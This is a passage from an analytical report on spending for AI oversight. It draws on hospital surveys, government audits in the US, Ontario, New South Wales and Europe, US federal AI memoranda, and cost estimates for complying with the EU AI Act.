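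There is better evidence about how hospitals oversee AI than about what they spend on oversight. The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their IT each year with federal funding, and a little over half respond. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises Paige Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 responses, published in *Health Affairs*. Of the 2,425 hospitals analysed, 65% used predictive models. Among those that did, 61% checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

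Those percentages seem to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey and reports similar rates on that count, but much higher rates when it includes hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models.

| Check, among hospitals using predictive AI | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Answered "don't know", 2024 |
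|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Conteh and colleagues cite a national figure of 58.1% for monitoring. This matches the strict count, so it doesn't mean that the other 42% of hospitals did nothing. Only about 3–5% seem to have reported no checking of a given kind. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, and nearly one in five of those people couldn't say what share of their models anyone had checked after launch.

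A bigger problem with these figures is that they combine one-time evaluation with ongoing monitoring. Hospitals reported the share of their models that had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that tested its sepsis model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as UW Health, where staff review their AI scribe every week. The question about accuracy has no time limit either, so a test from five years ago would count. The share of hospitals that repeatedly measure most of their models is probably below 58%, and could be far below.

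The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) says it is positive that most hospitals evaluate their tools but notes that some do so in more depth than others. This is more careful than the association's statement to the White House that hospitals "continually assess" all their models.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) combines 2024 survey data on the three kinds of check. Among hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% did all three on most or all of their models, about a fifth did one or two that widely, and 32.6% did none that widely. We would expect this pattern if building a team and getting access to the data were the main expense and each further check were cheap. The pattern could also arise because survey respondents tend to tick the same box on every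 line.

Hospitals have since acquired many more tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in 2025, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 69% used predictive AI, and 77% used generative AI, most often as an ambient scribe. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16. The study does not report rates of checking, so the most recent national figures on oversight are from 2024 and cover only predictive models.

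### Size, ownership and margins

Chang and colleagues also break down the 2024 answers by type of hospital. The last three columns below give the percentage of hospitals, among those using predictive AI, that checked most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Medium (100–399 beds) | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
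| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Belonging to a system makes more difference to checking after launch than size does. The gap is 24 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, and 12 points between large and small hospitals. This fits the fixed-cost argument, because a system can spread the cost of one team over many hospitals. It also suggests that a small hospital could check more if it had others to share the work with.

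The survey may exaggerate the gap, however. If a head office runs one check and reports it for 50 hospitals, the survey counts that check 50 times. The high figures for the 222 for-profit hospitals could therefore reflect decisions at a few large chains. A check on pooled data may also miss a fault that affects only one hospital.

Low rates of checking also matter less where hospitals use less AI. Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, and 62% of those don't report checking most of it after launch, which comes to 23% of all independent hospitals. Among hospitals in systems, 86% use predictive AI and 38% of those don't report checking most of it, which comes to 33%. Hospitals in systems are more likely to be running predictive AI without reporting checks on most of it, even though a larger share of those using it do report them. The figure is 34% for large hospitals and 28% for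 small ones, and large hospitals treat more patients, so a policy that helped only small hospitals would miss much of the problem.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to check AI models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had developed their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals that buy a model may lack the data and staff to test it, which a hospital that builds one already has.

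In the simplest version of the allocation model, a hospital's wealth would not affect the share it spends on oversight. The link between margins and oversight therefore suggests that fixed costs or a lack of skilled staff explain part of the neglect, although rich hospitals differ from poor ones in many other ways. They also have more AI to check. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with margins in the top fifth were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive AI, after allowing for size, ownership and other characteristics.

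Nong and colleagues suggest that a hospital might skip checks because of the cost, because it lacks technical skill or a financial incentive, because it underestimates the harm, or because it believes nobody requires them. A grant would help with the cost and the lack of skill, but it would do little for a hospital that doesn't think its models could hurt anyone.

### What 2.3% would buy

To roughly estimate whether a small hospital could afford to audit all its tools, suppose it has a combined budget of $5 million for IT, quality and safety and spends the Black Book median of 2.3%, or $115,000, on AI oversight. An analyst again costs $150,000 for 1,725 hours.

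The answer depends heavily on how many hours each tool takes to audit. Dividing Stanford's 115 hours between the two models gives 57.5 hours each, but that figure is realistic only if two tools predict the same thing for the same patients, so that one set of doctors' answers can be used for both. Tools that do different jobs would each need their own data, so 115 hours is a better estimate for a first audit and 75 hours for a repeat.

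| Hours per tool | 30 tools: hours a year | Full-time posts | Cost | Share of $5 million | Cost for 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5 | 1,725 | 1.0 | $150,000 | 3.0% | $50,000 |
| 75 | 2,250 | 1.3 | $196,000 | 3.9% | $65,000 |
| 115 | 3,450 | 2.0 | $300,000 | 6.0% | $100,000 |

The hospital can't audit all 30 tools every year on $115,000, even at the lowest figure. At 115 hours per audit, the money covers 11.5 audits. But 30 tools is a lot for a hospital with a $5 million budget. Ten is closer to the national average of 9.4 uses, although one use can involve several tools. Ten first audits would cost $100,000 and leave $15,000 for everything else.

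That remainder would not cover two hours of monitoring a month for each tool. That much monitoring would add 240 hours a year, or about $21,000, and put the hospital $6,000 over budget before it paid for any documentation, training or incident response.

The hospital could afford oversight if it concentrated on the tools that can do the most harm. Auditing its three riskiest tools every year and the other seven every third year would take an average of 5.3 audits a year and cost about $53,000. Monitoring brings the total to $74,000, well within the $115,000. A hospital at the 25th percentile in Black Book's survey, with 1%, or $50,000, still couldn't afford it.

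Large systems can afford much more oversight. A system with a combined budget of $100 million and the median share of 6.8% would have $6.8 million. Auditing 200 tools at 115 hours each would take 23,000 hours and cost $2 million. If such a system leaves tools unchecked, lack of money is probably not the main reason.

### The figures against the three standards

The surveys contain little about the legal standard, and none measured what compliance would cost or whether budgets cover it. The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate are voluntary, so they aren't part of that standard. Laws against discrimination do apply to AI, and a hospital that had never checked its models for bias might struggle to defend itself. Black Book found that only 22% of leaders were highly confident about producing an audit trail, which is a reason to worry about documentation but doesn't prove that hospitals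 are failing a legal duty.

By the growth standard, oversight of predictive AI did fairly well between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals using predictive models rose from 66% to 71%, while the share of those users that checked most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. As a result, the share of all hospitals that used predictive models without checking most of them for accuracy fell from about 24% to 21%. These figures count hospitals and don't measure spending, which could have moved differently.

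Generative AI is more likely to fail the growth standard. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024. In 2025 the figure was 61%, nearly double, counting only tools that hospitals had connected to their records systems. The 77% for 2025 also includes unconnected tools, so it isn't quite comparable with the 2024 figure. Oversight spending would have had to grow very quickly to keep up. In Black Book's survey, only 26% of leaders planned to raise the share for governance and safety by two percentage points or more in 2026, and 18% planned no increase.

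The harm standard requires an estimate of the harm a check prevents, and the Stanford audit allows a rough one for oncology. The oncology work took 88 hours, which cost about $7,650 at $87 an hour. If the oncologists would otherwise have chosen Epic's model, switching to Stanford's would flag 62 more of every 100 patients who might die within a year. Each additional flag would need to be worth about $123 for the audit to recover its cost over the first 100 such patients, ignoring the extra false alarms. In hospital medicine, the audit cost about $9,650 and supported the staff's existing use of Stanford's model, so it may have prevented no harm.

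## Governments: what auditors found about money for AI oversight

Hospital surveys depend on what managers choose to report. Public auditors can also inspect contracts, test reports and spending records. They have found many gaps in how governments oversee AI, but only gaps caused by a lack of money are direct evidence that oversight is underfunded. An agency may instead lack anyone with the skill to do a check, or have the money and skill but give the check a low priority. Its records may also be so poor that nobody can tell whether it did the check or what the check cost.

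### What the auditors examined

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies. Auditors also interviewed officials at these agencies and at the Department of Commerce. They chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common a problem is.

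The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers January to November 2025. It checks the Canadian province's AI projects against the province's AI rules and reviews how Supply Ontario, a purchasing agency, chose vendors of AI scribes for doctors.

In Australia, the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers 26 large agencies that account for 91% of the state's budgeted spending. Its chapter on AI looks at 15 projects and at ten agencies that use AI most or could gain most from it.

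*Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) compares 12 countries whose national audit offices belong to EUROSAI, the European association that published it. The offices worked through more than 92 shared questions between May 2024 and December 2025. Not every office could answer every question, so some percentages come from only five or six countries.

| Auditor | Money | Skilled staff | Priority | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
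| GAO | Agencies struggled to predict costs | All five agencies reported a shortage | No policy required staff to record lessons | Staff did not systematically record lessons from purchases |
| Auditor General of Ontario | No dedicated money for the AI strategy | 3% of staff had taken the AI course | Accuracy earned 4% of the points for scribes | 11 of 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security report |
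| Audit Office of New South Wales | No shortage reported for AI | Agencies reported limited AI skills | Half of the agencies had no AI policy | Most agencies did not track AI costs centrally |
| EUROSAI | 8 of 12 countries called money a barrier to AI | Every country that answered lacked AI experts | 56% had no way to evaluate AI projects | 6 of 11 countries had no separate AI budget |

### How much of the problem is money

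The European figure in the first column comes closest to showing that money is short, but it covers barriers to adopting AI, not to overseeing it. A country would count towards it whether it couldn't afford computers for AI or couldn't afford to audit a benefits tool. More countries complained about skills than about money, 11 of the 12.

There is some sign that a lack of resources has delayed oversight in the UK. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the top official at the science department gives an update on the parliamentary committee's recommendations about AI in government, which cover AI procurement, oversight of funding and the assessment of old IT systems. The department moved most of its deadlines from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later. It attributed the delays mainly to the allocation of resources and the need to embed the work across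 government. However, "resources" could mean staff as well as money, and if the department allocated them elsewhere, the delays also reflect its priorities.

UK departments face something close to a fixed budget. They have to find savings of at least 5% by 2028-29, worth nearly £14 billion in total, according to Global Government Forum's *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams*. That makes cuts to oversight plausible but doesn't show that any department has made them. In 2024, the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* named ageing IT, skills gaps and data problems as obstacles. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises audit and risk committees on overseeing AI but doesn't study spending. Gallagher (2026), in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong*, warns of a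 gap between the growing use of AI and many organisations' outdated systems. Replacing those systems would cost a lot, but most of that money would go to IT in general, not to oversight.

The ten agencies in New South Wales listed governance, sensitive data, skills and old IT systems as barriers to AI, but not money. In their cyber security plans, however, agencies ranked repairs by risk and by the funding or staff available, and some were at least four years from meeting the state's rules. These plans are better evidence of tight budgets than anything the Audit Office of New South Wales reports about AI.

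The US agencies worried more about the cost of tools than the cost of checking them. The Army rejected proposals for targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees. Officials at Project Linchpin, which is building the Army's AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it over time. A programme that makes this mistake may start with enough money for monitoring but later have to spend it on unplanned infrastructure costs.

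### Why missing AI budgets make shares unreliable

Five of the 11 countries that answered had a clearly defined AI budget. The other six paid for AI from wider budgets for digital services, innovation or particular ministries. Because the total AI spending in those six countries is unknown, nobody can work out what share of it goes to oversight.

The budgets that do exist are hard to compare. Five countries gave EUROSAI some breakdown of their spending, but they used different categories, and computing power often took the largest share. One breakdown classed 83% of the money as indirect support for AI, linked to high-performance computing. If that budget were €100 million and the country spent €1.7 million on oversight, oversight would take 1.7% of the whole budget but 10% of the €17 million that goes directly to AI. Both figures are correct, so people who disagree about whether oversight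 is underfunded could each cite one that supports their view.

Where countries tracked spending on governance and regulation separately, these were usually small items. This is only weak evidence that oversight gets too little money, because a national AI budget may include research grants and supercomputers as well as the tools a ministry has to check, and may leave out the regular ministry staff who check those tools.

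Individual agencies have the same problem. Most of the ten in New South Wales did not track their AI costs centrally or set AI budgets. Vendors are also moving from charging per user to charging for the computing each request uses, which makes bills, and therefore oversight's share of spending, harder to predict.

Governments with missing figures could be neglecting oversight or doing a lot of checking, so the gaps aren't evidence for either side. Without those figures, no one can apply the growth standard to most of these governments.

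### Too few people who can do the checking

All five US agencies told GAO that they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. VA officials buying a tool to help assess benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. The federal cybersecurity agency relies on experts to oversee the vendor of a tool that detects unusual network activity. It reported delays because it could not get enough of their time. Officials at the US standards agency said that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet, so skilled people have to adapt tests to each system.

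A staff shortage can look like underfunding in an agency's accounts. Suppose an agency sets aside $600,000 for four analysts but can fill only one post. It spends $150,000 on oversight, and an auditor who saw only that figure might recommend a bigger budget. Another $600,000 would add four more vacancies, because the agency can't fill the posts it already has.

But the shortage may be partly due to pay, since governments compete with technology companies for the same people and could probably hire more of them if they paid more. In the European audit, 78% of the countries that answered were relying on training to close the gap in government skills, while 33% mentioned measures such as recruiting specialists and improving employment conditions. An agency that can't raise its pay scales might do better to share a team with other agencies than to ask for a larger oversight budget.

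### How Ontario scored AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario published the scores from Supply Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, which show the agency's priorities more clearly than a budget could. Vendors first declared that they met a list of mandatory requirements. Evaluators then scored them out of 530, and Supply Ontario approved those with at least 371 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
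|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls, except the two kinds of report below | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats and related features | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, set-up, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
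| Outside report on security controls | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

Price and three other criteria together made up 5% of the points, so price can't have crowded out accuracy. Presence in Ontario carried almost eight times as many points as accurate notes. A vendor could score zero for accuracy, bias and every security criterion, losing 123 points, and still pass with 407. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could reach 371 only by getting full marks on everything else.

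The evaluators tested accuracy by having each vendor run its scribe on two simulated consultations and submit the notes, which medical professionals checked. They found mistakes in the notes of all 20 approved vendors. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine added made-up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Vendors produced the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

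More money for testing would have changed little here, because the test found the errors but the scoring gave them almost no weight. The evidence suggests that oversight was a low priority. Eleven approved vendors supplied no outside security report or certificate, and five supplied no threat and privacy assessments.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scores together gave them enough. That argument has some merit, since a mandatory requirement can be stricter than any number of points. But Supply Ontario relied on vendors' own statements that they met the mandatory requirements. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, which would stop a vendor from offsetting a low score for the accuracy of its notes with points for having a local head office.

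When a test is weak, the checking falls to doctors. OntarioMD, which helped evaluate the scribes, issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had done so. As at Vanderbilt, that review could take a lot of time that no oversight budget records.

The province also plans to use a facial recognition tool to check people's identity before they use government services online. The vendor had tested it on 214 people, a sample it described as "too small" in its report. The responsible ministry did not challenge the test and had no plan to monitor the tool for bias after launch. It has since told the Auditor General of Ontario that it will introduce the tool in phases, test it with diverse users and give people the option to prove their identity in person.

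### Which checks governments carry out

New South Wales agencies were better at the checks before launch. Of the 15 projects, 13 had gone through the state's AI risk assessment, and the other two had started before it existed. But four of the 15 had no cyber risk assessment. All ten agencies had considered who was accountable for AI, and eight had considered training. Only four had considered how AI should change their IT procedures, including testing before and after launch, and only one had considered AI in its procurement rules.

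These results fit the prediction that organisations complete the paperwork needed for a launch but neglect routine monitoring. They are an imperfect test of it, because "considered" could mean anything from a paragraph in a policy to a working system, and the Audit Office of New South Wales did not report how much each check cost.

European governments mostly measure whether AI saves time. Of the six countries that listed their indicators to EUROSAI, five tracked productivity or other efficiency measures, two tracked accuracy or other measures of model performance, and one tracked security. Among respondents, 78% reported productivity gains from AI, but only 44% had a mechanism for evaluating AI projects. Some of those gains may be real, but a government that doesn't evaluate its projects may not notice if a faster service is also making more mistakes.

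### What the US rules require

Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the main rules for how US federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22). The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights or safety.

| Duty | Memorandum | How often it arises |
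|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI strategy (large agencies) | M-25-21 | Once, within 180 days |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | M-25-21 | At least once a year |
| Monitor high-impact AI | M-25-21 | For as long as the agency uses it |
| Train staff and let people intervene in high-impact AI | M-25-21 | For as long as the agency uses it |
| Offer remedies or appeals to people affected | M-25-21 | Rises with the number of disputed decisions |
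| Set contract terms on data, privacy and lock-in to one vendor | M-25-22 | At each purchase |
| Authorise a system before launch | M-25-22 | Once per system |
| Oversee the system and its vendor | M-25-22 | Until the contract ends |

M-25-22 also encourages agencies to test a tool before buying it and throughout its life. When an agency evaluates a tool independently, it should use data that the vendor can't see and that resemble the data the tool will process.

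Neither memorandum brought new money, since only Congress can appropriate it. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), says agencies "must allocate appropriate resources", and directs them to use existing tools, processes and resources for AI governance whenever possible and to remove unnecessary requirements. Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government, but GAO does not break that down into deployment and oversight. Unless part of it is available for these duties, agencies will have to pay for the recurring ones from their ordinary budgets, much like an unfunded mandate.

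Agencies can escape these duties more easily than most mandates, because an agency can avoid nearly all the cost by not using AI for the decision. If it can't adequately reduce the risks of a high-impact tool, it has to stop using it. It can also obtain a waiver, but has to publish it with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An agency short of money therefore has a reason to decide that a tool is not high-impact.

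Money also can't fix a contract that leaves out oversight. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. As a result, officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Two other programmes tested tools before committing to them. Maven, which analyses military imagery, gave several vendors small contracts first. The General Services Administration tests AI models before awarding multi-year contracts for a chatbot service, and officials said such tests also show whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

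### One tool from purchase to upkeep

The cost of overseeing one AI tool can fall on several organisations, as it does with the seatbelt cameras in New South Wales. Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, began using AI in July 2024 to find drivers and passengers without a properly fastened seatbelt. The system can scan more than 100 million trips. A private company supplies the AI, which builds on cameras the state already used to catch people holding phones.

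Much of the oversight happened before launch. At Transport for NSW's request, a university research centre estimated that the project would prevent 17–26 deaths and 41–62 serious injuries over five years. The agency worked out privacy controls with its lawyers and the state's Privacy Commissioner and wrote them into the contract. The state's AI Review Committee examined the project, and parliament amended the law in 2023. Some of this work probably cost the transport agency nothing, because other public bodies did it.

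Once the cameras were running, human review became a recurring cost. The AI only filters the photographs. At least three people look at every possible offence, and officers at Revenue NSW, a separate agency, make the final decision on a fine. The Audit Office of New South Wales does not report how many photographs the AI flags. If the AI flags one in every 1,000 of 100 million trips, three 30-second reviews of each flagged trip take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time posts at 1,725 hours a year. If it flags one in 100, the reviews take 25,000 hours, or more than 14 posts. A more accurate model could therefore save reviewers a lot of time, but part of the saving would go to Revenue NSW rather than the agency that pays the vendor.

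Upkeep includes auditing regularly, tracking results and comparing data from several sources, including complaints. Drivers can ask for a review of a fine or go to court, so they and the courts bear some of the cost of errors.

The state has a strong reason to pay for all this, because a driver who gets a wrong fine knows about it and can challenge it. Errors were harder to see in another FEMA tool, which used aerial images to assess disaster damage. Staff found that it could not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues elsewhere, and FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026 it had retired the tool. FEMA had also bought the tool without the data rights it needed to share the results with other agencies, which monitoring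 could not fix.

### What it would cost to fill the gaps

Agencies could reply that auditors are asked to find gaps and seldom weigh the cost of filling them. The Audit Office of New South Wales wants agencies to complete all required assessments of AI tools by June 2027, but does not estimate how much work the assessments would take or how many faults they would find. The Auditor General of Ontario wants AI scribe vendors to supply outside security reports every year. Vendors would pass at least some of that cost on to doctors, and small vendors might leave the market.

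Auditors mostly compare what an agency did with rules, policies and good practice. Their findings therefore show more about whether the agency met the legal standard than whether it met the harm standard, since a missed step may have done no harm. In one case, the VA retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO criticised the VA for not recording the lessons, which could have helped its other suicide prevention projects, but the VA had already made the most important decision by retiring the tool before it went into full use.

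Agencies' failure to fix known problems may not be specific to AI. Across all the controls auditors examined in New South Wales, including those on grants and purchasing cards, repeat findings rose from 33% to 42% of all findings in a year. An agency that leaves problems unfixed in its ordinary spending will probably do the same with AI, however much money it has for oversight.

But these objections don't show that the gaps are too expensive to fill, and the costs of two of the Ontario recommendations differ widely. One is to make sure that all staff take the course on AI risks, which about 53,200 of the 55,000 had not taken by August 2025. If the course lasts an hour and staff time is worth C$50 an hour, training the rest would take C$2.7 million of working time. The other is to give accuracy more weight in future purchases and set a minimum score for it. Supply Ontario could do that for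 almost nothing, and even a much better accuracy test would be fairly cheap. If doctors marked 50 notes from each of 20 vendors, at 15 minutes a note and C$150 an hour, the test would cost C$37,500. Training the remaining staff would cost about 70 times as much, so it would need to prevent about 70 times as much harm to be equally good value.

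## Companies and regulators: where compliance money goes

Oversight required by law can add to a company's existing oversight or replace some of it. Suppose a company spends €100,000 a year on monitoring its AI tools, and a new law requires documents that cost €40,000 a year to prepare. If the company raises its oversight budget to €140,000, it can continue the same monitoring. If the budget stays at €100,000, only €60,000 is left for monitoring. A company that already keeps most of these documents for its own use will pay much less than €40,000 to comply.

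A task is funded when θh + r + e > vc, where e is the loss a company avoids by satisfying an inspector. A legal duty raises e, and raises it most for work that an inspector can easily see. A finished document is easier to inspect than a year of careful monitoring, so there is some reason to expect laws to favour documents.

### How researchers priced the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices. The main estimate of what those duties cost predates the law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) worked from five requirements that the European Commission was then considering. For a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they listed the tasks each requirement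 would involve, priced the staff time at €32 an hour, and added outside services and a fifth of a full-time post.

| Requirement | Cost per system per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 12% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 37% |
| Total | €29,277 | 100% |

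On these figures, 63% of the money spent complying with the law would go to human oversight and work on robustness and accuracy, and 27% would go to documents and user information.

Companies pay extra to prove that they comply. For a new certificate, Renda and colleagues allow €4,800 for the 150 hours the company needs to write its technical file, and €18,200 for a notified body, an outside organisation with the authority to certify products. The notified body would spend 16 hours reviewing documents, 14 hours auditing data and records, and 19 hours testing the system. Adding this €23,000 to the €29,277 brings the first-year cost to about €52,000. Documents, reviews and audits then account for 45% of the total, and testing and human oversight for 50%.

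A company can also seek approval through its quality management system, the set of procedures it uses to develop and check its products. Renda and colleagues estimate that a 100-person firm with no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get a first product approved, then €71,400 a year. A firm that only had to upgrade its system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at first. These figures came mainly from one expert at Philips, who described a small company launching a medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought these estimates were the most realistic.

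Of the €71,400 a year, €9,000 pays for an audit and €62,400 pays for a full-time employee to maintain the quality system and update the technical documents. That salary is more than twice the annual cost of meeting all five requirements for one AI system, and the employee mainly looks after procedures rather than measuring how well the AI works. A company with ten products can spread the €71,400 across them, at about €7,000 each, but a company with one product bears all of it. Small organisations are therefore hit harder, as they are by the minimum cost of checking a hospital's tools.

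Several of the study's assumptions are doubtful. Most experts at one workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the rate for the in-house hours would raise the annual cost per system from €29,277 to about €40,000. The study also leaves out legal advice, which small firms often have to buy. But its time estimates date from before language models could draft technical documents, so some of the paperwork should now be quicker.

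### Where the €31 billion came from

The annual €29,277 is 17% of the €170,000 development cost. That percentage became the basis for the estimate in the title of *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In it, Mueller also warned that a small or medium-sized business could pay up to €400,000 to comply.

The €31 billion is about 17% of €182 billion, the higher of the study's two forecasts for total AI investment in the EU between 2021 and 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which it had assumed to be 10% of the total. Even for those systems, the full 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements.

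To allow for existing good practice, Renda and colleagues assumed that the best-prepared industry, IT, would already be doing half of the required work and that other industries would gradually catch up. This reduced the cost per system to €18,629 by 2025, or 11% of the development cost. With that discount and the 10% assumption, the same investment forecast gives a five-year cost of €2.4 billion. Adding certification raises the total to €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's figure.

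CEPS thinks Mueller probably got the €400,000 by adding the €330,000 for setting up a quality system to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A company that already has a quality system would pay less. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting the cost of quality systems, while Commission staff said they had left it out because most companies making AI already have such systems.

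CEPS was right about the €31 billion, but its own estimate is uncertain. The researchers chose one half as the figure for existing practice without measuring what companies did. The 10% share of high-risk systems is also an assumption, and at 20% the €2.4 billion would double. The forecast may also be too low because it converts each year's investment into a number of systems and counts one year's costs for each, which could leave out the upkeep of systems that companies bought earlier and still use.

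The larger figure is still being used. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, put it in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article arguing for lighter rules on machinery and medical devices.

### Newer figures

Better estimates are scarce because the high-risk duties have not started. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that there are "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses. It instead uses the Commission's 2021 assessment, which estimated a maximum of about €10,000 for a high-risk system if the company already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

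Eunews (2025) reported a newer Commission estimate that lighter technical documentation for small and mid-sized firms would save at least €225 million a year. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, which put the total cost of the five requirements in the EU at €347 million to €726 million in 2025 and attributed only 15% of the cost per system to documents and record-keeping. Both estimates could be right if the saving includes certification and quality systems, or if far more systems turn out to be high-risk. Otherwise, either the 2021 cost estimate is too low or the new savings estimate is too high.

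The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion in savings by 2029, but it covers administrative costs across a whole package of digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the package's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings. An estimate that counts only the hours companies save is incomplete, because the work done in some of those hours may have prevented harm.

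### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires. The Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so the Act is now partly in force.

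| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
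| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some of the changes could move effort away from paperwork. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans, and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies still have to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. Businesses had told the Commission that monitoring varies greatly between industries, so a flexible plan may well be more useful than a uniform one, though inspectors will find it harder to compare plans across companies. Small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality system, which previously only the very smallest could. Quality systems are expensive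 to maintain, so this could save them more than shorter forms would.

The exemption for older systems is more worrying. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major repairs. Suppose a diagnostic tool for private clinics goes on sale in 2027, and monitoring in 2029 reveals a fault that requires a redesign. On the 2021 figures, the developer would have to pay up to €52,000 for compliance and certification on top of the repair. Medical device law still applies and may force the developer to act. But the developer may patch a minor fault rather than redesign the tool properly, or may not look very hard for faults.

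### What companies say they spend

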